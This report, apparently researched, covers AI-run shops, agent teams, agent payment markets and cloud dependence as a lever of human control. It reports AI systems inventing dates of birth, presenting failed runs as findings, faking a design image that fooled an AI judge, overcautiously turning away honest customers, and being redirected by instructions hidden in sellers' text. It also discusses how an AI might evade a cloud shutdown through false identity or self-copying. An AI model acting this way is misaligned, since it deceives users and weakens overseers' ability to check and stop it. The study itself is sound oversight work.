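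The result is slightly better than it looks. Every sale came through a Google advertisement. Fable turned 1.7 percent of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business run by people. At the human rate, the same clicks would have brought Fable's five businesses about $1,640 instead of $698. The businesses spent roughly $1,710 in total, so they would have nearly broken even if the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil. A person with $1,000 and three days might well have lost money too. Andon Labs concludes that the models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close.

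Some of the obstacles had little to do with commercial skill. Sign-up forms asked for a date of birth, which an AI system doesn't have. Gemini twice made one up, while Fable refused, calling it "a false statement about identity". An honest agent therefore currently needs a person for some steps that a dishonest one can complete alone. Astra wouldn't accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and it filed 21 requests for a person to do something, although nobody was supposed to help the models.

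### Why a day of programming is a poor guide

These results seem odd because the same models often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. But success at those jobs doesn't necessarily mean that the models can manage a shop for a day, or that they will soon be able to manage one for a month.

The Remote Labor Index suggests that the length of a job is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. The index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as the one a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the newest results, in which Claude Fable 5 passes on 15.8 percent of projects, up from 2.5 percent for the best agent when the index began less than a year earlier. The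 models do no worse on projects that took the professionals a long time. They can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't do some jobs that are quick for a person, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game.

A shop manager does many short jobs of different kinds each day, and one that the model can't do may spoil the rest. Programming also gives unusually clear feedback, because the programmer usually has a description of what the code should do and can run it to see whether it works. Luna had no such test for an order of candles. It could discover that the order was a mistake only if the candles failed to sell and it connected that failure to the order.

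Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar pattern when it tried to automate its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October round that tested six models on 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that 65 percent is a fail, because Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision. The models were better at clearly defined work, such as data analysis, than at work that needed judgement.

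*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Epoch has also handed one kind of work, making basic charts, over to AI, because Fable 5.1 usually gets them right on the first attempt. Firms seem likely to hand over work one task at a time like this, long before a model can do a whole job.

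Memory is one reason a whole job is harder. A language model's training ends before it starts work, so what it learns on the job lasts only while it stays in the text the model is reading, or in notes the model later consults. An employee who writes a policy and then spends weeks dealing with someone who breaks it can usually remember the policy without looking it up. This gap narrowed in 2026, at least in simulation, where note-taking and reminder tools help the best models keep going for a year. Luna's lapse in August suggests that real shops still have more to keep track of than a simulated one.

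Models have also become harder to cheat. Vending-Bench 2 includes suppliers who try to exploit the agent, and the leading models bargain with them or find other suppliers. But haggling with a simulated wholesaler is probably easier than resisting an office full of people trying, for fun, to get a tungsten cube for almost nothing. Astra now has the opposite problem of turning away honest customers, which will make a shop fail just as giving away its stock would.

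AI systems seem to have improved least at checking their own work. In one Epoch task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then reported the blank results as an important finding about the models. In the November round, Hong found that models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people.

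The Center for AI Safety gets better results by adding a second agent as a critic, which opens the files, compares them with the client's brief and sends the work back. But its attempt to replace the human judges with an AI judge failed. The AI judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3 percent. For one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom. Anyone who opened the 3D model would have seen a crude, misshapen block, but an AI judge that can't use the software properly won't notice. A firm without people would have to rely on AI judges like this one, and its customers would often be the first to find the mistakes.

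### Teams of agents

A larger automated firm would have many agents, as Dwarkesh Patel imagines, and Andon Labs' shops already have several each. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks set in an AI consultancy and an AI software company. The teams were better at meeting business goals but worse at following ethical rules. Agents working on one narrow part of a problem overlooked limits that applied to the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others.

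In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (November 2026) traced much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for somebody else. Psychologists have studied this in bystanders since the 1960s. Agents in teams checked less than agents working alone and more often ignored or deflected a problem. Naming one agent as the safety lead helped, as did having the coordinating agent publish a safety specification. Putting the agents in a group chat or having them criticise one another's work didn't reliably help.

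The first remedy resembles Daniel McCallum's approach on the Erie railway, where he gave each superintendent authority over a particular stretch of line. Clear responsibility may also explain why a critic improves freelance work when mutual criticism does so little for safety, since the critic has only one job and cannot leave it to anyone else.

These findings count against Patel's hope that copies of an AI manager will simply pool what they know, because the agents failed to act on problems even when they could talk to each other. They are weaker evidence that firms will always need human managers, because the safety lead that helped was an AI agent. The researchers appointed it, but a coordinating agent could presumably learn to make such appointments.

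### Few employees or nobody in charge

The number of people a company employs is a poor measure of how much humans direct it. Someone who runs a company alone with a dozen AI agents may set all the goals, approve every large payment and switch off any agent that misbehaves. Andon Market is closer to the reverse, with several human employees who take their daily instructions from software.

| Trial | AI in charge | Length | What people still did |
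|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A month | Supplied the money and restocked the shelves |
| Project Vend, second phase | Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | Several months | Opened new sites, added software and kept changing the setup |
| Andon Market | Luna, on Claude models | Since April 2026 | Supplied $100,000 and the lease, served customers, restocked shelves, reviewed and carried out a dismissal |
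| Stockholm café | Mona | Since spring 2026 | Signed the lease, supplied the budget and worked as baristas |
| iPhone app | GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 hours | Supplied a working app, $350, a computer and accounts |
| Seven-model trial | Seven models, including Qwen 3.8 and Grok 4.5 | 72 hours | Supplied $300 and a computer each, cancelled the invoices and closed the email accounts |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon | 77 hours | Supplied $1,000 per business, wrote the rules and fielded requests for help |

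The agents had a good deal of freedom in how they did business, and in the last two trials they even chose what to sell. But in every case people set the overall aim, which was to make or grow money, and could end the trial when they liked. They could also undo much of the damage. Bottleneck Labs voided all of Qwen's invoices, though it couldn't unsend the spam. In Stockholm, Andon Labs signed the lease, so the landlord can pursue the company for the rent whatever Mona decides.

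Fortune reports that Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs describes its businesses as having zero human "decision-makers". That's a fair description of an ordinary day, when no person chooses the stock or sets the prices, but it's less accurate for the decisions that matter most to the people involved, such as the decision to dismiss someone from the shop.

Losing money also keeps these businesses dependent on people. The café can't cover its costs, so it will stay open only as long as Andon Labs is willing to pay for it. An agent that made enough to buy its own computing would no longer need anyone to renew its budget, and its owners would have less reason to monitor it closely. But they could still shut it down, just as Anthropic could have shut down Claudius's vending machines at any time, even though they were mostly making money by the end of 2025.

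## Do AI agents trade with one another?

The AI-run businesses in these trials dealt mostly with human customers. In an autonomous AI economy, AI systems would do much of their business with each other, too fast for people to approve each deal. Parts of the financial markets have worked this way for years. Trading programs there are much simpler than today's AI agents, but their most famous failure is a good guide to how people can lose control of a market they own and regain some of that control.

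### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the main US share indices, already down more than 4 percent from the previous day's close, fell another 5 to 6 percent in a few minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints these figures from the summary of a report by two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

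*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' account of how the crash began. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it held. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the group could have given the sale to a broker or managed it manually, but it used a program. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

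High-frequency traders and other dealers bought many of the contracts at first, but such dealers hold very little for long. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the dealers' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund group wanted to sell. The dealers soon resold the contracts, often to one another. This raised trading volume, so the group's program sold faster even though few new buyers had arrived. Other traders bought E-minis and sold the underlying shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market.

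By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050, under 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. The price then fell 12.75 points, or more than 1 percent, in about half a second. The last 6 points took five thousandths of a second, according to an account by CME Group, the exchange's owner, on the SEC's website.

At that point the exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter and cancel orders, but no order could go through. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise, but many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

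Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders traded in the same pattern during the crash as on the previous three days. There was no obviously faulty program to switch off. The crash came from how the programs affected one another, which their owners would have been unlikely to discover by testing each program alone.

Regulators responded to the 2010 crash with more automatic trading halts. The United States had used market-wide circuit breakers since 1988, but the crash didn't trigger them. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* reports that the SEC lowered the market falls that trigger a halt from 10, 20 and 30 percent to 7, 13 and 20 percent. According to the SEC, a fall of 7 or 13 percent normally stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent stops it for the rest of the day.

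Since April 2013, exchanges have applied price bands to individual shares, blocking trades outside a range around a share's recent price and pausing trading if the price stays at the edge of the range. More than 90 percent of shares that reach the edge move back within five seconds, according to the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019), which made the bands permanent. Under the first version, some shares paused repeatedly on August 24, 2015, because they kept reopening at inaccurate prices, and the exchanges had to redesign the reopening auctions.

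These rules gave people back some control without requiring them to act faster. People set limits on the machines in advance, and other machines enforce those limits. The method depends on an exchange that every trade must pass through and a regulator with authority over that exchange.

### Agents that bargain for people

Language models can trade in ways that a stock-market program can't, because they can describe goods, ask questions and haggle. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market for 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco. In December 2025 an AI interviewer spent under ten minutes asking each employee what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and made offers in the office messaging system, with no set procedure for bargaining. The employees couldn't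 intervene or approve deals.

The agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Employees rated the deals as fair on average, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference to its results. The choice of model mattered more: in parallel test markets, agents using a stronger model got better prices than agents using a weaker one.

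One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another agent's principal told it to buy itself something for under $5, and it spent $3 on 19 ping-pong balls. Because it was following an instruction, the purchase does not show that the agent had its own demand for goods. People owned all the goods and handed them over in person at the end. The agents made the individual deals without human direction, but the market was unusually friendly because the people they represented were colleagues and Anthropic supplied the money.

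Microsoft researchers built a less friendly one. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with an AI agent. A customer might want certain Mexican dishes from a restaurant with outdoor seating. The customer's agent could search, send messages, receive offers and pay, and the researchers told it to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price. They scored a purchase as

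*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*,

where *V* is what the order is worth to the customer, *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The researchers set *V* at twice the average price of the dishes. For an order that costs $15 on average, a purchase at $12 would therefore score 18. The same purchase without the outdoor seating would score minus 12.

When the researchers gave the agents the three best-matching businesses, the best models came close to the highest possible total score. With ordinary keyword search, they did better than an agent that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes without asking about the seating. Longer lists of search results made the agents choose worse. As the list grew from 3 businesses to 100, customers' gains fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, by 44 percent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65 percent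 with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

The shopping agents also tended to accept whichever offer arrived first. The first offer won between 60 and 100 percent of the time, and the third almost never. Bansal and colleagues calculate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. If real shopping agents behaved like this, the market would reward fast replies more than good food, as high-frequency trading rewards speed. Some businesses in the simulation also cheated, with invented awards, fake reviews or text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but several weaker models often sent all their payments to the cheating business.

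The models in this study are more than a year old, and newer ones may compare offers more thoroughly. The businesses and customers also never learned from earlier deals, so cheating didn't damage their reputations.

### Do agents invent an economy?

In both markets, people told the agents to trade. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, tried to find out what agents would do without that instruction. They ran 24 simulated worlds, each with six agents based on models from OpenAI's GPT family or the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day plus 0.08 each time it called the model, and stopped for good when it ran out. The simulation lasted 25 days, but an agent that earned no energy would last less than two weeks. Each day there were three cybersecurity puzzles, with rewards of 14, 22 and 34 units, and only one agent could work on each.

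The agents could send messages, transfer energy, stand for office and vote. In most worlds, the prompt included an instruction to survive but none to trade, lend, cooperate or keep promises.

Zhang and Shang first ran one world without paid work. Its agents exchanged 83 messages and chose leaders but transferred nothing to each other. In the 12 main worlds, which had paid work, agents made 86 transfers. Many were rescues, in which one agent gave another just enough to cover the next day's charge. Zhang and Shang also identified 18 loans and three trades of a vote for a task, all three in worlds where an elected agent assigned the work. One election winner later admitted to another agent that it had broken a promise to it.

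The economy was small and failing. Agents in the main worlds solved 62 puzzles and earned 944 units, but they were charged roughly four times that, so they mostly used what the researchers had given them at the start. Two of the 12 worlds had no transfers. The comparison with an economy without work also rests on a single world, whose agents used up their permitted model calls and stopped while they still had energy.

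Giving the elected agent control over the work made the agents more unequal. The researchers measured inequality by averaging two Gini coefficients, one for access to work and one for energy. A Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one member has everything. Control over the work raised the average by 0.085, but it also left fewer puzzles unassigned and shortened the longest periods an agent went without work.

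Zhang and Shang conclude that economic relations emerged from scarcity and from rights over the work. Nobody told the agents to lend energy or sell their votes, but the researchers supplied a transfer command, an elected office and a shortage, which made lending and vote-trading fairly obvious things to do. The models had also learned from a great deal of human writing about loans and elections. In Anthropic's trial, an agent arranging for someone to spend a day with a dog apologised for a slow reply, saying it had been busy moving house. Anthropic suspects that it was playing the part of a person online. An agent could likewise offer a loan because it is imitating what people write.

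The strongest evidence that the agents weren't merely repeating patterns from human writing is that they responded more to consequences than to words. Transfers continued when the researchers removed the instruction to survive or replaced political terms with neutral symbols. When running out of energy no longer stopped an agent, transfers across four matched worlds fell from 41 to 1, though agents still competed for office and work. But a good imitation of people would change in the same way, because people wouldn't give food to somebody who didn't need to eat. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a capable model that had never read about commerce.

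"Emergence" is a reasonable word if it means that the agents use what they learned from people without being told to, but it's too strong if it means that they invented economic life. Even the weaker meaning matters for human control, because a loan between two agents moves resources regardless of where they got the idea.

### What the payment records show

Outside the laboratory, agents mostly buy computing and data. The best-documented payment system for them is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025. When a program requests something from a website, such as a search result, the site replies with a price and the web error code "402 Payment Required", which gives the system its name. The program then repeats its request with a signed promise to pay. An intermediary checks the signature, records the payment on a blockchain and covers the network's fee. The purchase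 requires no account or human approval.

FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), a Chinese summary of research by the blockchain analysts Chainalysis, reports that 87 percent of these payments are for 10 cents or less. The largest category of purchases is the use of AI models, followed by data and search. A card network couldn't profitably process a three-cent payment, because its fee might exceed the price.

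The payments are numerous, but their total value is small. By the autumn of 2026, Chainalysis had counted more than 138 million on Base, the blockchain that carries most of them, according to Grigera Naón's *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (2026). In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) counted 198.9 million across three blockchains since the launch, worth a total of $52.7 million. For comparison, the mutual fund group's program in 2010 sold contracts worth about 36 times that total in 13 minutes.

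Much of the $52.7 million wasn't ordinary commerce. About half remained after Hodge, of the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two sources, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. In late 2025 much of the activity was speculation, a lot of it apparently in joke cryptocurrencies. Inflating the count is also cheap because the intermediary pays the fees. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted total of only $15.0 million over 109.6 million payments, while OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, cites $24 million for a single 30-day period. The three totals cover different periods and use different filters, but they are too far apart to put much trust in any headline figure.

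It's harder still to tell which payments come from AI. The blockchain shows that software paid, but not whether an AI system controlled the wallet, as the data company Bitquery points out. A simple script that buys a weather forecast every hour leaves the same record as an agent that decided it needed one. Hodge used two tests. The looser one counted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The stricter one also required activity over several months, and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. Payers who passed the looser test made 7.5 percent of the remaining $25.6 million in payments, or about $1.9 million, while those who passed the stricter one made 0.6 percent, or about $150,000.

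These tests would miss an agent that buys one thing repeatedly at a fixed price, so the true share could be higher. But Hodge estimates that agents moved only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026. At that rate, they would take at least nine months to move $100,000, the amount Andon Labs gave its AI shop manager, Luna, to spend.

Some other systems make a person's role clearer. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed mandates to show that a user authorised a purchase, and in April 2026 Google gave it to an industry standards body, the FIDO Alliance. OpenZeppelin reports that the major card networks have launched their own schemes. The Machine Payments Protocol, which the payments company Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo built with help from Visa, is closer to x402. It lets an agent authorise a spending limit at the start and then make small payments within it. Dune, a blockchain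 data company that sells through the protocol, reports that Visa contributed a version for cards. The protocol carried about $25,000 in its first few weeks, starting in mid-March 2026. Ordinary card payments don't appear on a public ledger, so outsiders can't count what agents spend through them in the same way.

Most of these payments go from a program to a business that sells data or computing. Trade between agents is rarer. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day* gives a running total of $1.0 million settled between agents. Of the agent payments it tracks, 87 percent come from 446 addresses, and it identifies the agent behind only 584 of the 39,843 addresses that have ever paid. These are rough figures from a single data site, but they fit Hodge's description of a few busy programs and many brief trials.

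None of these sources measures how much trade has no human principal at either end. Blockchain records alone can't answer this because they don't show who set up a program, funded its wallet or legally owns it, and registering an agent's owner is voluntary. The share is probably close to zero, because somebody has to fund a wallet before an agent can spend from it. Abandoned agents may be the most likely exception. An agent with $100 in its wallet could make 2,000 five-cent purchases after its owner had forgotten about it. The agents in Zhang and Shang's simulated worlds came closer to having no principals, but the researchers controlled everything the agents traded.

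Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is weaker evidence of an independent economy than the payment records. The agents there mainly post and comment. People set them up and can tell them what to write, so when an agent announces a new currency or demands its freedom, the idea may have come from its owner.

### Keeping agent markets steerable

Real trade between AI agents is still small enough that people have time to design the markets for it. *Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues, argues that safeguards have to be in place beforehand because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant. The paper also expects personal assistants to negotiate with each other faster and faster, since each user would want an agent that can try more offers than other people's agents.

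One proposal is a separate currency for agents. Suppose two people's assistants want the same holiday flat for the same week. One user cares most about the beach and the other about public transport. The assistants could bid, and the one that gave way would receive agent currency to spend on something its user wanted more. If prices in the agent market collapsed, the people supervising the currency's exchange for ordinary money could halt the exchange before the losses spread.

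The bidding for the holiday flat is also a simple auction, which Tomašev and colleagues suggest as a way to divide scarce resources fairly. How fair it is depends on the agents' budgets. If agents bid in dollars, the richer user's agent can outbid the other every time. If they bid in a separate currency, whoever runs the market could give all users the same allowance, although this would help less if rich users could buy more. Tomašev and colleagues also propose "mission economies", markets that would direct large amounts of computing towards public goals.

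Hodge found, however, that 99.6 percent of the money on x402 had so far moved in USDC, a digital token that keeps the value of a dollar. Sellers want to pay their bills with what they earn, so a currency that is hard to exchange is worth less to them. The paper itself calls a fully sealed agent economy useless.

A more modest proposal is to use verifiable credentials, which are digitally signed statements that anyone can check, for example that an agent acts for a particular company. They would have exposed the restaurants with invented awards in Microsoft's simulation and would help to establish who is behind a payment, although a signature proves only who made a statement, not that it is true. Existing agent registers are far from providing such credentials. ASPERN reports that only 12 percent of the agent registrations it examined include a readable description, and that ten addresses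 wrote 38 percent of all the ratings of agents.

Partial insulation already works in the stock market, where price bands block trades at extreme prices while normal trading continues. An agent market could similarly cap how much an agent may spend in a minute, or delay large payments until a person has seen them. As with shops that ban AI agents, a market that adopted such limits when others did not would probably lose business, which is the collective action problem that Tomašev and colleagues describe. US exchanges solved this problem after 2010 because the SEC oversaw all of them and approved one set of bands for the whole market. Agent payments run over several blockchains and card networks in many countries, and no regulator has authority over them all.

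## How much digital industry depends on the cloud, and who controls it?

An AI agent has to run on a computer, and somebody else usually owns that computer. Luna, the AI shop manager, runs on Claude, and Anthropic rents much of the computing for Claude from cloud companies such as Amazon and Google. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of the specialised chips in their data centres, using other firms' designs. Luna's shop also needs a bank or card company to take its customers' money. A business like Luna's is cloud-mediated, meaning it runs on computers that another company owns and rents out over the internet. If nearly all AI businesses are cloud-mediated, a few companies could in principle switch nearly all of them off.

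### Where someone could cut off an AI business

| Link | Who could cut it off | How soon the business would stop | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip companies, and governments that restrict exports | Not for years, since installed chips keep working | Other makers, stockpiles, smuggling |
| Data centres | The owner, the electricity supplier, the government | At once, or when backup power runs out | A site elsewhere |
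| Cloud provider | The provider, or a court or government that can give it orders | Within minutes | Another provider, or servers of one's own |
| Model provider | The company that serves the model | Within minutes | Another company's model, or an open-weight one |
| Payment services | Banks, card networks, issuers of digital currency | When unpaid bills fall due | Another bank or currency |

An AI industry needs new chips and a good deal of human labour to grow or to replace worn-out equipment. Cutting off the chips would prevent both, but it would do little to a business that is already running. A cloud or model provider can act much faster and can cut off a single customer. Payment companies can do this too, even when the payment is in cryptocurrency. Circle, which issues the USDC used in most x402 payments, can freeze tokens held at a particular address.

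Providers do use these powers. In January 2021 Amazon Web Services stopped hosting the social network Parler over violent posts, days after the attack on the US Capitol. Parler was offline for about a month before returning with another host. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. In both cases the provider could cut the customer off quickly, but the customer later regained service.

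### Three measures of dependence

People quote three different figures for dependence on the cloud. The first is the share of firms that buy any cloud service. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) puts it at 53 percent of EU businesses in 2025. The share was 17.8 percent in 2014, according to The Brussels Times' *EU cloud computing use surges, adoption triples in a decade*, and now ranges by country from 79.2 percent in Finland to less than a quarter in Romania. Large firms are more likely than small ones to buy cloud services. Latvia's Central Statistical Bureau found that 44.1 percent of all firms there paid for them, but 83.4 percent of large firms did. Counting all firms equally therefore probably understates how much of the economy uses the cloud.

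The share of firms that pay for cloud services is also a poor measure of how much each firm depends on them. According to EUbusiness, 85.2 percent of the EU firms that pay for cloud services use them for email and 71.7 percent for office software, but only 28.2 percent rent computing power to run their own software. That is about 15 percent of all EU firms. Renting computing power is closer to what an AI business does, and losing it would probably do more damage than losing email for a day.

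The second measure is the share of computing work that runs in the cloud. TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3* cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that the cloud handled 36 percent of workloads in 2025, the same share as computers on firms' own premises. But a workload isn't a standard unit, since a payroll program and a huge AI training run might each count as one. Spending is easier to count. Firms worldwide spent a record $129 billion on cloud infrastructure in the first quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q1 2026*, up from $68 billion in the third quarter of 2023. These totals leave out what firms spend on their own computers, so they don't give the cloud's share of all computing.

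The third measure is the leading providers' market shares. At the end of 2025, Amazon had 28 percent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 21 percent and Google 14 percent, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) shows their combined share rising from 61 percent in the third quarter of 2023 to 63 percent in the third quarter of 2025. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* also uses Synergy's data and puts the share at 67 percent for the second quarter of 2026. The increase from 63 to 67 percent may come partly from how each report defines the market.

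Some national markets are more concentrated. In Britain, AWS and Microsoft each have up to 40 percent of customers' cloud spending, according to *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) by the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator. Kirkwood reports in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (2026) that European providers had only 15 percent of their home market in 2024.

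Three American companies receive 63 percent of the world's cloud spending, but only about 36 percent of workloads run in the cloud. If the companies' share of cloud workloads matched their share of cloud spending, they would run about 23 percent of all workloads. That is a large share for three companies, but most computing would still run elsewhere.

### Hosted AI and AI on people's own machines

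AI depends on other people's computers far more than digital industry in general does. Almost everyone who uses ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude reaches it over the internet, because the developers don't release the files of their main models. The alternative is an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run on their own hardware.

The figures on open-weight models are a year old and patchy. In late 2025 Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that open-weight models accounted for 11 percent of businesses' use of language models. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models, found that open-weight models handled about a third of the text going through it. But every request on OpenRouter goes to a hosted service, even when the model is open-weight. A firm can also download a model for free but rent the computers to run it, and the cloud company that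 owns those computers can then switch the model off.

So the share of AI that people run on their own machines must be smaller than the share that uses open-weight models. Suppose open-weight models handle between a tenth and a third of AI use, and a quarter to a half of that runs on users' own hardware. Self-run AI would then be 3 to 17 percent of the total. The quarter to a half is a guess. The lower end of the result seems more likely, because neither of the 2025 figures covers the enormous number of people who simply open a chatbot. A reasonable central estimate is that hosted services handle more than 90 percent of AI use.

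Nobody can check this estimate properly, because no one collects usage data from models on private machines. Download counts are a poor substitute, since one person may download a model and never open it, while a company may run thousands of copies from a single download. Surveys of spending also miss self-run AI because it generates no subscription fees. "Hosted" AI doesn't always run on computers rented from a cloud company, either. Google and Meta run much of their AI in their own data centres, which the cloud market figures don't include.

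Small open-weight models run on a good laptop, but the largest need several data-centre chips, which few people have at home. An organisation that wanted to run a capable AI manager beyond the reach of every cloud company would probably have to buy servers and find somewhere to power and cool them.

### The outage of October 2025

Much of AWS's Northern Virginia region failed on October 19 and 20, 2025, showing what can happen when part of a large cloud provider stops working. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*, the messaging service Signal went down, as did most of Amazon's own services and thousands of websites and apps, while Slack and Zoom had problems.

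AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to two copies of a program interfering with each other. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services rely on. Programs find it through the Domain Name System, which translates a service's name into the numerical addresses of its machines. Those addresses change constantly, so AWS had automated the updates. One program produced new lists of addresses, and three copies of another, called the Enactor, applied them. Each Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but only once, before it started applying the list.

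That night one Enactor ran unusually slowly. By the time it reached DynamoDB's main address in the region, a second Enactor had installed a much newer list there, which the slow one overwrote with its older list. The second Enactor then deleted old lists, as designed, including the one now in use. This left DynamoDB without any addresses in the region, and the automation could not repair the damage.

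Engineers found the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses within about two and a half hours. The outage lasted about twelve hours more because other automated systems had failed in turn. The software that tracks physical servers had so many delayed tasks to retry that it stopped making progress, and AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers slowed incoming requests and restarted parts of the system. Another program kept taking healthy machines out of service until engineers turned that function off.

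The Northern Virginia outage is a useful natural experiment because it affected some customers and not others. Customers who kept copies of their databases in other regions could still use them, although updates to and from Northern Virginia were delayed. Servers that were already running stayed up, but for hours customers couldn't start new ones. An AI agent on one of the running servers could have kept working as long as it didn't need any of the broken services, but it couldn't have added servers there.

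The outage was short and mostly affected one region of one provider, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a month-long shutdown. But it showed that dependence can be wider than customers realise. Some people in other parts of the world couldn't sign in to AWS because the sign-in relied on Northern Virginia. AWS's engineers had to repair some of their internal tools before they could make much more progress on the recovery.

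A year later Microsoft had a longer outage. Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours* (2026) reports that a routine capacity upgrade set off a cascade of server failures, disrupting hospitals, courts, airlines and other businesses in at least 74 countries. A Microsoft executive quoted in Kelly's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) said one cause was a "latent defect" that overloaded servers. The outage affected email and office software, which most European cloud buyers pay for.

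### Does dependence on the cloud mean human control?

There is a fairly strong case that an ordinary AI business today depends on cloud companies that people control. People run the few large providers, whose terms of service let them suspend customers. Providers also generally ask for a name and a means of payment before renting out a server. An AI system that has to keep paying a cloud company needs a continuing source of money, and its payments leave a record.

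But these checks only work on businesses the provider can recognise. An agent that rented a server under a false identity, much as Gemini made up dates of birth for sign-up forms, would look like any other small customer as long as it paid its bills. Even if the provider sees a customer using a great deal of computing, it cannot easily tell whether a person or an AI system is making the customer's decisions.

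A provider that couldn't find the right account would have to shut down many others as well, which would do far more damage than closing one customer's account. Shutting down a whole region would also stop hospitals and banks, and the outages in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of the harm. Executives might accept that harm in an obvious emergency, but they would have good reason to hesitate if they only suspected a problem. The more the economy relies on AI in the cloud, the more damage a general shutdown would do, even though providers could still carry one out.

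Open-weight models weaken model providers' control in particular. Once a developer releases a model's files, it can't recall them, and anyone with suitable hardware can keep using them. Some AI systems have copied themselves to other machines in controlled tests, though a copy still needs computing power that somebody pays for. The point of control therefore moves from the model to the hardware, which is harder to hide because a large data centre needs a building and a lot of electricity.

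Providers in rival countries are a bigger problem for any plan to shut down AI everywhere. An American court can give orders to Amazon but not to Alibaba, one of China's largest cloud providers, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. A business that lost its account in one country might rent servers in the other. It would still be under human control, because either government can close data centres on its own territory. But shutting down everything would require both governments to agree, when each might gain from letting its own systems run.

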